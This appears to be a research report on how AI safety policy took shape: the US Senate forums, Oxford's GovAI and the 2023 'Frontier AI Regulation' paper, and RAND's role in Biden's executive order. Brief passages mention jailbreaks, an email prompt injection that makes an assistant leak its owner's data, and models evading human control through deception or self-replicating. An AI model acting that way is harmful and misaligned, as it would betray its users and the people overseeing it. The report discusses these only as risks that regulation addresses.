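The balance between civil society and industry varied across the Senate's forums. Two weeks before the first one, Deborah Raji of Berkeley complained online of "a severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Venkatasubramanian told the same outlet, "We don't let the fox design the henhouse." Raji was on the guest list, and an account from the trade association CDIA also names Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics expert, and Janet Murguía of the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS. They sat with the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other companies.

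Gabby Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, judged the ninth forum, on national security, perhaps the least balanced of the series. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil-liberties groups and one from a union. The eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", had 17 guests, among them Janet Haven of Data & Society. Schumer began by asking all of them to estimate the probability of doom from artificial general intelligence, so Haven, who worked on discrimination, had to start with a question that others had chosen.

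### What the researchers said about it

Venkatasubramanian was the bluntest in saying that civil-rights researchers had been pushed aside. He told Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that there was a push to treat long-term risk as "the only thing we should care about". Civil-society groups got Senator Cory Booker to attend their Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023, but Raji still thought the other side was far better organised.

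Kak, back at AI Now after her time at the FTC, objected to the public letters about AI's dangers. According to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, she told a journalist that the tech leaders who wrote them were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Academic researchers and others also signed, but the letters did bring new people to prominence in a debate in which Kak and her colleagues had worked for years.

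Nelson responded publicly in June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence warning about extinction. She and Venkatasubramanian joined more than 150 researchers and policy practitioners in signing a different kind of statement, the "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" from the main academic conference on fairness in computing. VentureBeat reported the signing in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. In September, Nelson became an adviser to the Leadership Conference's new Center for Civil Rights and Technology.

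The Leadership Conference told OSTP that discrimination was "a concrete, imminent harm", while the harm from existential threats was speculative. It also said that acting on present harms would help to prevent a later crisis. If so, the two agendas need compete only for time, though Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress had very little of it.

### The reply that the order carried both agendas

The executive order is the best evidence against the claim that civil-rights researchers were pushed aside. Of its eight policy sections, one covers safety and security, another covers equity and civil rights, and others cover workers, consumers and privacy. In the civil-rights section, Biden asked for guidance on AI in tenant screening and in hiring by federal contractors, and for a report on AI in criminal justice. If his staff had dropped the earlier agenda for the newer one, they would not have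 written these provisions or cited the Blueprint as a source.

Buchanan answered a related charge in December 2024, at the CSIS event where he looked back on the administration's AI policy. A speaker on an earlier panel had said that the Blueprint and the executive order read as if they came from a different administration than the national security memorandum on AI, which Biden had issued that October. Buchanan replied that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people." He credited Nelson and her team with leading the work on the Blueprint, and said the order made much of its vision "more concrete", though with a narrower scope.

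His answer is more convincing about the policies than about the people. Nelson, Venkatasubramanian, Friedler and Richardson had all left at least a year before the memorandum appeared, so "the same people" can't be literally true of the Blueprint, though it may be true of the order and the memorandum. The panellist had also grouped the order with the Blueprint, which doesn't support the displacement claim. The sharper change came with the memorandum, which was about using AI for national defence, an area the Blueprint had left largely to the defence and intelligence agencies' own principles.

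The civil-rights researchers can fairly answer that a section in an order matters less than the president's attention or a law. They have a good case that they were pushed aside in Congress, though it adopted neither licensing for frontier models nor the Blueprint. Displacement is too strong a word for what happened in the executive branch in 2023. The reversal came later, on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked both the equity order and the order on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* described his administration as "actively rolling back" policies against AI bias, and more than 200 researchers signed a letter defending the evidence behind those policies.

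### How separate the two research fields are

The displacement claim assumes that the two groups of experts were separate. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and then a check by a language model. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed based on the terms in that person's papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

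Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two people in the same camp. For two groups of about this size, random pairing would give roughly half. The camps were also less connected through chains of co-authors than expected by chance. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs had a link, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

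The headline figure of 83.1 percent overall exaggerates the gap, however. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' stayed within their own camp. These numbers produce the headline figure only if the calculation leaves out authors with a mixed label, who made up 51 percent of the network. The finding that a few people hold the fields together is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but with shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4 percent.

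In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that ethics and safety researchers both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics research dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety research more with anticipated risks from AI's capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a venue but pursue separate agendas, which reasonably describes the executive order.

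Neither study covers policy staff. Venkatasubramanian, Friedler and Mislove are the kind of computer scientists who publish at these conferences, but Nelson is a sociologist, Richardson is a lawyer, and Buchanan and his CSET colleagues mostly wrote policy reports. The co-authorship study makes it plausible that an office hiring from one field would meet few people from the other. It can't show whether people from the two fields worked together in government, where Buchanan, Mislove and Mulligan all worked in the same White House office.

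## Did the idea of regulating frontier models come from Oxford?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, made the fullest early case for treating the most capable AI models as a separate regulatory problem. Its 24 authors worked for think tanks, universities, a law firm and several AI companies. Only four listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as an affiliation, and GovAI had left Oxford University by then. But many of the 24 had met or worked together through one Oxford institute, which had been studying the subject for years before ChatGPT.

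### How AI governance became a field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member, describes a tiny group that at first worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI then hired more people to work on AI, and some of them concluded that a technical solution to AI safety would be of little use if developers and governments didn't adopt it.

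Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, joined in 2017 to start a programme on that problem. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of one of his early talks at Stanford, lists his questions, including which actors matter, how to avoid an international arms race, and what options exist for governing AI globally. It describes the deadline for solutions as "unknown, but plausibly impending". Dafoe was drafting a research agenda at the time, which he published as *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). According to Sandberg, the agenda and the programme gave the field a name, a plan and a home.

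The programme was still small. In its report for 2018, GovAI counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Dafoe put the group at "almost a dozen" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. Two new project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, filled one and a half posts between them. Five years later, both were lead authors on the frontier regulation paper.

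GovAI's publications from 2018 cover the malicious use of AI, China's AI strategy and the balance between attack and defence in war. They are a clear source for the worries in the 2023 paper, but much less so for its proposals on what a national regulator should require of companies.

GovAI became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. Sandberg attributes its departure to restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Getting one small, already approved grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails, an amount of work that one administrator turned into a unit called "the Oxford". This is the institute's side of the dispute. Ough's outside account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also reports a complaint of "administrative headwinds", but the complaint comes from FHI's closing statement.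 FHI shut on 16 April 2024.

Dafoe, who had done the most to establish the field at Oxford, joined DeepMind in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. He is now Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance.

### Fellowships and where they led

GovAI also trains people. Its seasonal fellowships bring newcomers to Oxford for three months to carry out a research project under supervision, and its research scholars stay for a year. The first fellowship cohort had four people and very little structure. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* gives the later numbers:

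| Programme | Period | People |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal fellows | 2022 | 12 |
| Seasonal fellows | 2023 | 24 |
| Seasonal fellows | 2024 | 37 |
| Research scholars | From the start of 2023 | 13 |

Former fellows went to Britain's AI Safety Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At least one went to the AI Now Institute, where several of the civil-rights researchers had worked, so there was some overlap in whom the two groups of experts recruited. Of the first research scholars, one now leads a team at the British think tank Demos, another runs a major programme at RAND, and a third founded an organisation for talks between American and Chinese researchers. GovAI's 2025 report added the US Senate to the list of destinations.

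GovAI chose these examples, and it doesn't give the share of fellows who went into government. The dates matter more, because only the dozen fellows of 2022 and the few before them could have been in place when ChatGPT appeared. The programme was too small to have staffed the beginning of the response to AI risk, and it grew because of that response.

A single researcher can still influence policy. Lennart Heim joined GovAI as a winter fellow with little experience, then became a research scholar and later a staff researcher. Within two years, governments were asking for his advice on regulating AI through computing power. He then moved to RAND. GovAI says his work "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", though it is describing its own alumnus. GovAI also lent staff to the British government and sent it memos before the 2023 summit.

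### What the 2023 paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personalised disinformation with little instruction, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

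The authors did not think any model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify, but they used the word "could" in the definition because nobody could reliably predict when dangerous abilities would appear. They wanted regulators to assume that the next generation of models might have them. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even lethal ones. Researchers had already turned a drug-discovery program into a tool that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, but the authors thought more specific laws should deal with systems like that.

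They argue that three problems make frontier models different from most software.

**Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. Users also find new abilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and connecting it to a calculator or search engine can do the same. A test before release may therefore miss what the model can do a year later. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether the sudden jumps are real.

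Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. An attacker can also make an AI assistant leak its owner's data by hiding instructions in an email the assistant will read.

AI models can proliferate beyond their developers' control. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. When Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer releases it.

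Most proposals at the time regulated AI according to its use, with stricter rules for hospitals or the police, for example. The paper objects that criminals and hostile governments would not seek a regulator's approval. Its central argument is that oversight has to start while a developer is still building a model, because the model may have abilities the developer has not noticed and may spread beyond recall. This argument depends on all three problems. If developers could find every dangerous ability in advance, or could recall a leaked model, rules on use would be much easier to defend.

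The proposed system has three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Governments, companies, academics, ethics and safety experts, and consumer representatives would agree on what developers must do. The first standards would be to assess dangerous abilities and controllability, let outside experts test the model, match its release to the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what developers are doing through disclosure, reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
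- **Compliance.** The options run from voluntary certification, through an authority that can impose fines, to a licence for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one.

The rule on matching release to risk has four levels. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology would need no extra restrictions. If the assessment leaves serious doubt about a model's risk, the developer would limit who gets the weights and watch the model for perhaps a year. An assistant that can help design vaccines but might also predict which pathogens could escape immunity would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users. A system that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

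Critics attacked the paper mostly over licensing. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom the authors thank for feedback, published a long reply that July, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power in a few hands and might make society less safe. The authors had treated licensing as an option to use only if the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They also thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

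They listed many of the same objections themselves. Licences could entrench the leading companies, governments could abuse the power to block a model, and companies could capture a regulator that relied on their expertise. The plan also assumes that frontier models will remain expensive. If millions of people could build one, they said, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen society's defences. They also considered their own definition too imprecise for law. One possible fix, which they offered without recommending it, was to cover any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Biden's executive order used the same figure that October.

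### The 24 authors and their work in government

The table gives each author's affiliation in July 2023, with the six lead authors first. A dash means only that no government post is well documented.

| Author | Affiliation in July 2023 | Work in or for government |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI; CNAS | Seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, 2022 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Google DeepMind | — |
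| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Safety Institute from October 2023; later the prime minister's AI adviser |
| Anton Korinek | Brookings; University of Virginia; GovAI | — |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | — |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | — |
| Shahar Avin | Cambridge (CSER) | — |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Earlier, the US energy research agency ARPA-E |
| Justin Bullock | University of Washington; Convergence Analysis | — |
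| Duncan Cass-Beggs | Centre for International Governance Innovation | Earlier, head of strategic foresight at the OECD |
| Ben Chang | Andrew W. Marshall Foundation | — |
| Tantum Collins | Harvard | White House, from 2021 by Buchanan's account |
| Tim Fist | CNAS | — |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto; Vector Institute; OpenAI | — |
| Alan Hayes | Akin Gump (law firm) | — |
| Lewis Ho | Google DeepMind | — |
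| Sara Hooker | Cohere For AI | — |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Member of the NSCAI, 2019–2021 |
| Noam Kolt | University of Toronto | — |
| Jonas Schuett | GovAI | Earlier, advised the UK government on AI regulation |
| Yonadav Shavit | Harvard; contractor for OpenAI | — |
| Divya Siddarth | Collective Intelligence Project | Seconded to Britain's taskforce, 2023 |
| Robert Trager | GovAI; UCLA | — |
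| Kevin Wolf | Akin Gump | Ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, 2010–2017 |

At least nine of the 24 authors had worked in or advised a public body, or soon would, but their roles varied widely. Brundage's job concerned energy research, Cass-Beggs worked for an intergovernmental organisation, and Horvitz sat on an advisory commission while employed by Microsoft. Wolf had left the Commerce Department more than six years earlier. Only Collins, Leung, Siddarth and Anderljung clearly worked on technology policy inside a government in the years around 2023.

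Buchanan credits Collins, who goes by Teddy, and other colleagues with the early chip controls. This makes Collins a direct link between the White House group and the frontier paper, though he was affiliated with Harvard when it came out.

Leung's career is the strongest single piece of evidence for Oxford's importance. She helped found GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships before becoming governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. In October 2023 she took a large pay cut to become chief technology officer of Britain's new AI Safety Institute, Perrigo reported in Time. There she designed and oversaw tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role described in the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. In September 2026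 she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

A count like this can show that officials and authors knew each other and that governments wanted to hire people who held these views, but not that the paper changed a decision. The count has no comparison group, and 24 prominent authors on banking regulation would probably include as many former officials. The author list is also unusually broad. It includes people who commented on a draft or attended a workshop, and according to a note, inclusion doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

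Earlier joint work is a better guide to where the paper came from. Two of the six lead authors, Anderljung and Korinek, were affiliated with GovAI, and a third, Leung, had helped to found it. O'Keefe had written a 2020 paper with Leung and Dafoe on sharing the profits of advanced AI. Whittlestone had written *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with Leung, Anderljung and others. So at least five of the six had worked at GovAI or published with its staff. "Oxford" is a fair description of the network that linked the lead authors, who set the paper's direction, but it doesn't describe their employers well.

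### Rival sources for the same ideas

Some of the content probably came from AI companies. Eight of the 24 authors gave an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation, and Shavit did his work as an OpenAI contractor. The authors also took some methods directly from the companies. For example, they say that a model's ability should count as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly easier than it would be without the model, and they note that OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 that way. But as with the voluntary commitments, company staff who had come from Oxford could have brought ideas with them, so the list of authors doesn't show whether an idea came from the companies or from Oxford.

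The idea of licensing AI did not start at Oxford. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve some algorithms before sale. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, developed an existing proposal. It cites a poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. It also cites calls for licences from Jason Matheny and from the Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Sam Altman testified.

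European lawmakers had a separate debate about "general-purpose AI". The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, so governments then had to decide what to do about models with no fixed use. A French draft of May 2022 put duties on the makers of such systems, and EU governments agreed a version in December. This is strong evidence that regulating models, as well as their uses, did not begin with the 2023 paper. Anderljung and colleagues say they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU law, and they describe frontier AI as a narrower category.

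They also credit the civil-rights side of the field, placing their risk assessments in "a long tradition in AI ethics" of disclosing what a model can do and where it fails. The requirement for external audits has a similar history. They say governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, so the paper itself does not argue for neglecting the civil-rights side's concerns.

The paper's own contribution was to combine FHI's concern about catastrophe with the idea of foundation models, which Stanford researchers had named in 2021, and with ordinary regulatory tools from aviation, medicine and finance. The result was a text that legislators could use. GovAI lists citations of the paper in expert testimony to both houses of Congress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, cited it in his Senate testimony of 26 July, less than three weeks after it came out.

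### What later texts kept

Britain's papers for the Bletchley summit define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The July paper's definition also begins with "highly capable", but the British one covers a model because it is advanced, whether or not anyone suspects it of being dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues write in the July paper that some of them preferred a definition of this kind, because a regulator could apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched on 26 July 2023, had also defined frontier models by comparison with the best existing models, so the British wording is closer to the Forum's than to the paper's main definition.

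Before the summit, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a guide to what those policies might contain, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The guide evidently had several sources. Like the July paper, it includes tests for dangerous abilities, outside scrutiny, security for model weights and safeguards that depend on assessed risk. It also includes ways to identify AI-made content, which were in the White House commitments but not among the paper's standards. Its section on "responsible capability scaling" resembles the policy that Anthropic had published in September.

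American state laws are closer to the paper in some respects:

| Text | Whom it covers | Main duties | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Foundation models that could be dangerous; 10^26 calculations as one option | Risk assessment, outside testing, reporting, whistleblower protection | An option |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Models above 10^26 calculations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, whistleblower protection | No |
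| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Developers of foundation models above 10^26 calculations | Published safety framework for the largest, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Large developers of models above 10^26 calculations | Safety framework, incident reports | No |

SB 53 resembles the paper in the most telling way. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers three of the paper's four examples of danger, all but disinformation: help with chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The law also applies to foundation models, the paper's term, and uses the number from the paper's appendix.

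The bills resemble the paper, but this doesn't prove that they borrowed from it directly. Several other groups had taken up the ideas by then. The executive order had made 10^26 the standard American figure before any of these bills existed, and its definition of a dangerous model also included weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. State legislators could have copied the order without reading the paper. SB 1047's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. After vetoing that bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of California academics for advice, and their report was a more immediate source for SB 53.

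Legislators adopted many of the paper's ideas about standards and visibility, but none of these laws requires a licence, which was the idea critics feared most. GovAI has continued to work on the ideas that legislators adopted. In 2024 its researchers designed a way to grade companies' safety frameworks and worked with Britain's institute on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

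### Where the word came from

Anderljung and colleagues did not coin the expression "frontier AI", although their paper introduces it with the words "what we term". Anthropic was already writing about "frontier" models in March 2023. The earliest easily dated official use is from 7 June, a month before the paper, when Downing Street announced that its summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". On 21 July the White House commitments referred to models more powerful than the current "industry frontier".

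The official term can't have come from the published paper, because the June announcement came first. It could still have come from the authors, who had held a workshop on a draft and several of whom knew British officials. It could also have come from company executives, who had met Sunak in May and whose firms commonly used the word.

Some critics reject the term "frontier" altogether. In *The Harms of Terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued that it recalls colonial conquest and serves as hype for the few companies that build the largest models. A practical objection is that a model can stop being "frontier" when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Anderljung and colleagues avoided this problem by tying their definition to danger, but a regulator then has to judge a model's danger before knowing whether the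 rules apply. A fixed compute threshold is easier to apply, but they pointed out that better algorithms would gradually let developers build equally capable models below it.

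## Who shaped the safety provisions of the US executive order?

The safety and security section (section 4) of President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created a federal reporting rule triggered at 10^26 calculations, a threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that July. Staff at RAND, which Jason Matheny had run since 2022, contributed to the section, and RAND has acknowledged giving advice. The dispute is over whether RAND staff supplied the section's main ideas or helped officials write down their existing ideas.

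### What section 4 required

The central rules cover what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model". As defined in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this is a large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples match three of the four dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation*: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. The Commerce Department was to work out detailed criteria, and until then these thresholds applied:

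| Who reports | Threshold | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training plans, who holds the model weights, security measures, test results |
| Owners of computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with fast links between machines | Location and total computing power |
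| American cloud companies, under rules that Commerce was to propose | A foreign customer trains a model above 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to check who their foreign customers were.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, probably because models of DNA and proteins need far less computing power than chatbots. A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

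Developers were to report the results of red-teaming done under guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write. Until the guidance was ready, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

A president needs a law that authorizes any new duty on companies. Biden required the reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. He based the cloud rules on emergency economic powers, as the White House (2023) told Congress on the day he signed the order.

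Section 4 also covers companies that make synthetic DNA to order. The White House science office (OSTP) was to write a framework for screening orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

Section 4 did not require a licence for any model, and it gave no official the power to stop a company from training or releasing one.

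### RAND's work on AI policy in 2023

Jeff Alstott also went from the White House to RAND. His written Senate testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), lists posts at OSTP and the National Security Council. He had earlier managed work on AI and biosecurity at IARPA, Matheny's old agency. He also kept a role in government while at RAND, and the chair introduced him at the hearing as both a RAND scientist and an expert for the National Science Foundation (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

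Officials had ordinary reasons to ask RAND for help. It runs four federally funded research centres, so advising agencies is a large part of its business. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who testified beside Alstott, said they had both left government fairly recently and that the government had "a dramatic shortage of AI talent".

In April 2023 both Matheny and Alstott wanted licensing. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported Matheny's call for a licensing regime. Alstott was showing congressional staff of both parties a licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He emailed it on 19 April to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay, and stressed that it was "not a RAND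 report". The order does not include licensing, the best-documented RAND proposal of that spring.

Matheny also made RAND's case in public. He testified to a Senate committee in March (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*; Matheny, 2023). *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) includes him on the witness list for a House science committee hearing in June. On 19 September Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations for the federal government.

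According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told RAND staff in late October that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected from the White House the following week. He evidently knew when the order was coming and thought RAND had contributed to it. But "informed" could mean anything from supplying a background paper to drafting a clause, and the head of a think tank has reason to tell staff that their work matters.

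### What Politico found and how RAND described its role

Politico's Brendan Bordelon made RAND's part in the order public in mid-December 2023, when he reported that RAND staff, some of whom had recently worked in the Biden administration, shaped parts of it. He had also obtained a recording of an internal meeting at which other RAND employees worried about the organisation's work on AI. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism after taking Open Philanthropy's money. Bordelon discussed his findings a few days later with a colleague, Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*.

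Bordelon was troubled by the advisers' connection to a movement and its money, though he did not think it unusual for former officials at a think tank to keep advising the White House. He said the funding made it hard to find critics in Washington willing to speak on the record, and that think tanks "across the board" were saying the same thing. The September hearing is some evidence against that last claim. Dewey Murdick, whose think tank CSET had the same main donor, testified after Alstott and disagreed with him about biological weapons. Murdick thought chatbots changed little because "the information barrier is already extremely low".

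Retellings of Politico's story describe RAND's role quite differently. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND conducts research and shares it with policymakers, but the article itself says RAND's help extended to drafting the final documents. Senator Ted Cruz summarized the story in a September 2024 letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee. According to his summary, Politico had reported that Alstott and others provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions.

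Cruz took the spokesperson's version as an attempt to play down RAND's role, but it may amount to admitting a larger one. The opinion site Liberty Nation quoted an AI researcher who had told Politico that RAND was the "initial recommender for key provisions", which made it an "influence operation" and more than a source of technical help. A few early recommendations could matter more than many pages of drafting done to an official's instructions, because a recommendation may be the reason a provision exists, while such drafting affects its wording.

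### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Cruz claims in his letter that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. As evidence, he tells the reader in a footnote to compare the testimony with the order, but that comparison gives a more mixed result.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 | Match | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters: report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters; no security standard; identity checks for foreign customers only | Partial | January 2021 cloud order; chip export rules |
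| Models above 10^26 operations: require security against theft and leaks | Developers report their security measures; no minimum standard | Partial | July company commitments; *Frontier AI Regulation* |
| Independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with power to hold a model back | Developers report their own test results; no independent review or power to stop a release | Partial | July company commitments; NIST |
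| A safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing comparable | Absent | None needed |
| Identity checks on customers for gene-synthesis services and machines | Customer screening, enforced only through research funding | Partial | Existing federal guidance |
| Screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, with a shared and regularly updated system | A common screening framework with continuing updates; no set length; enforced through research funding | Close | Existing federal guidance |

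Cruz was wrong that the order adopts five of Alstott's six recommendations, though it does address roughly five of his six subjects. Alstott's testimony recommended requiring companies to secure their models and submit to outside review, while the order mostly requires them to tell the government what they are doing.

The order kept less of the third recommendation than of the others. Alstott compared it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves rocket launches, and he told senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI likely to kill millions. Section 4 didn't create that authority. In May 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, announced its own plans for government testing of AI before release, according to Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026).

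Even the cluster rule, which looks similar, has a different threshold from Alstott's example of a computer with more than 10,000 advanced chips. A leading chip in 2023 performed about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold, or perhaps a quarter as many counting the fastest low-precision arithmetic.

These gaps are weaker evidence against RAND's influence than they look, because Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create a regulator or ban the release of a model. The White House had to work within existing law. It could not order every DNA company to screen its customers, but it could attach conditions to research grants. If RAND had given the White House the same six recommendations in private, government lawyers might have turned them into much the same text as the order's.

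Cruz is less careful in the rest of his letter. He presents section 4 as a plan to control speech, but its closest provisions cover work on labelling and detecting AI-made content. He also calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company funded it.

### Other sources for the same measures

The identity checks have the clearest earlier source. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's order cites it, uses its definitions, and extends the checks to AI training and foreign resellers. RAND may have suggested the extension, but the basic measure was nearly three years old and came from a Republican administration.

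Export controls are a likely source of section 4's technical style. "Dual-use" is the standard trade-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The October 2022 chip rule defined restricted chips by computing performance and connection speed, and the order defines clusters by the same two kinds of measure. Commerce Department staff and Ben Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, already worked with such definitions. Alstott had worked on technology and national security in the same White House, so he could have learned this approach there too.

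The seven companies' July commitments explain the order's interim list of tests better than Alstott's testimony does. The companies had promised to look at biological and related weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, and self-replication. The order's list has the same four subjects in the same sequence. Alstott called for red-team tests but did not mention self-replication. White House officials had negotiated the commitments, so they could have copied the list from their own document.

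The most striking match between the testimony and the order is the figure of 10^26, which Alstott described in his written statement as several times larger than any AI system made before. But the figure had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, two months before he testified. It is also the first power of ten above the largest models at the time, so two people looking for a threshold that would spare existing systems could easily have picked it independently.

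Gene-synthesis screening was established policy before 2023. The health department first issued guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010, and section 4 of the order requires OSTP to build on existing government guidance. People who doubted Alstott's warnings also supported the measure. Murdick, for example, thought chatbots added little to the danger but still put DNA screening among the more urgent steps.

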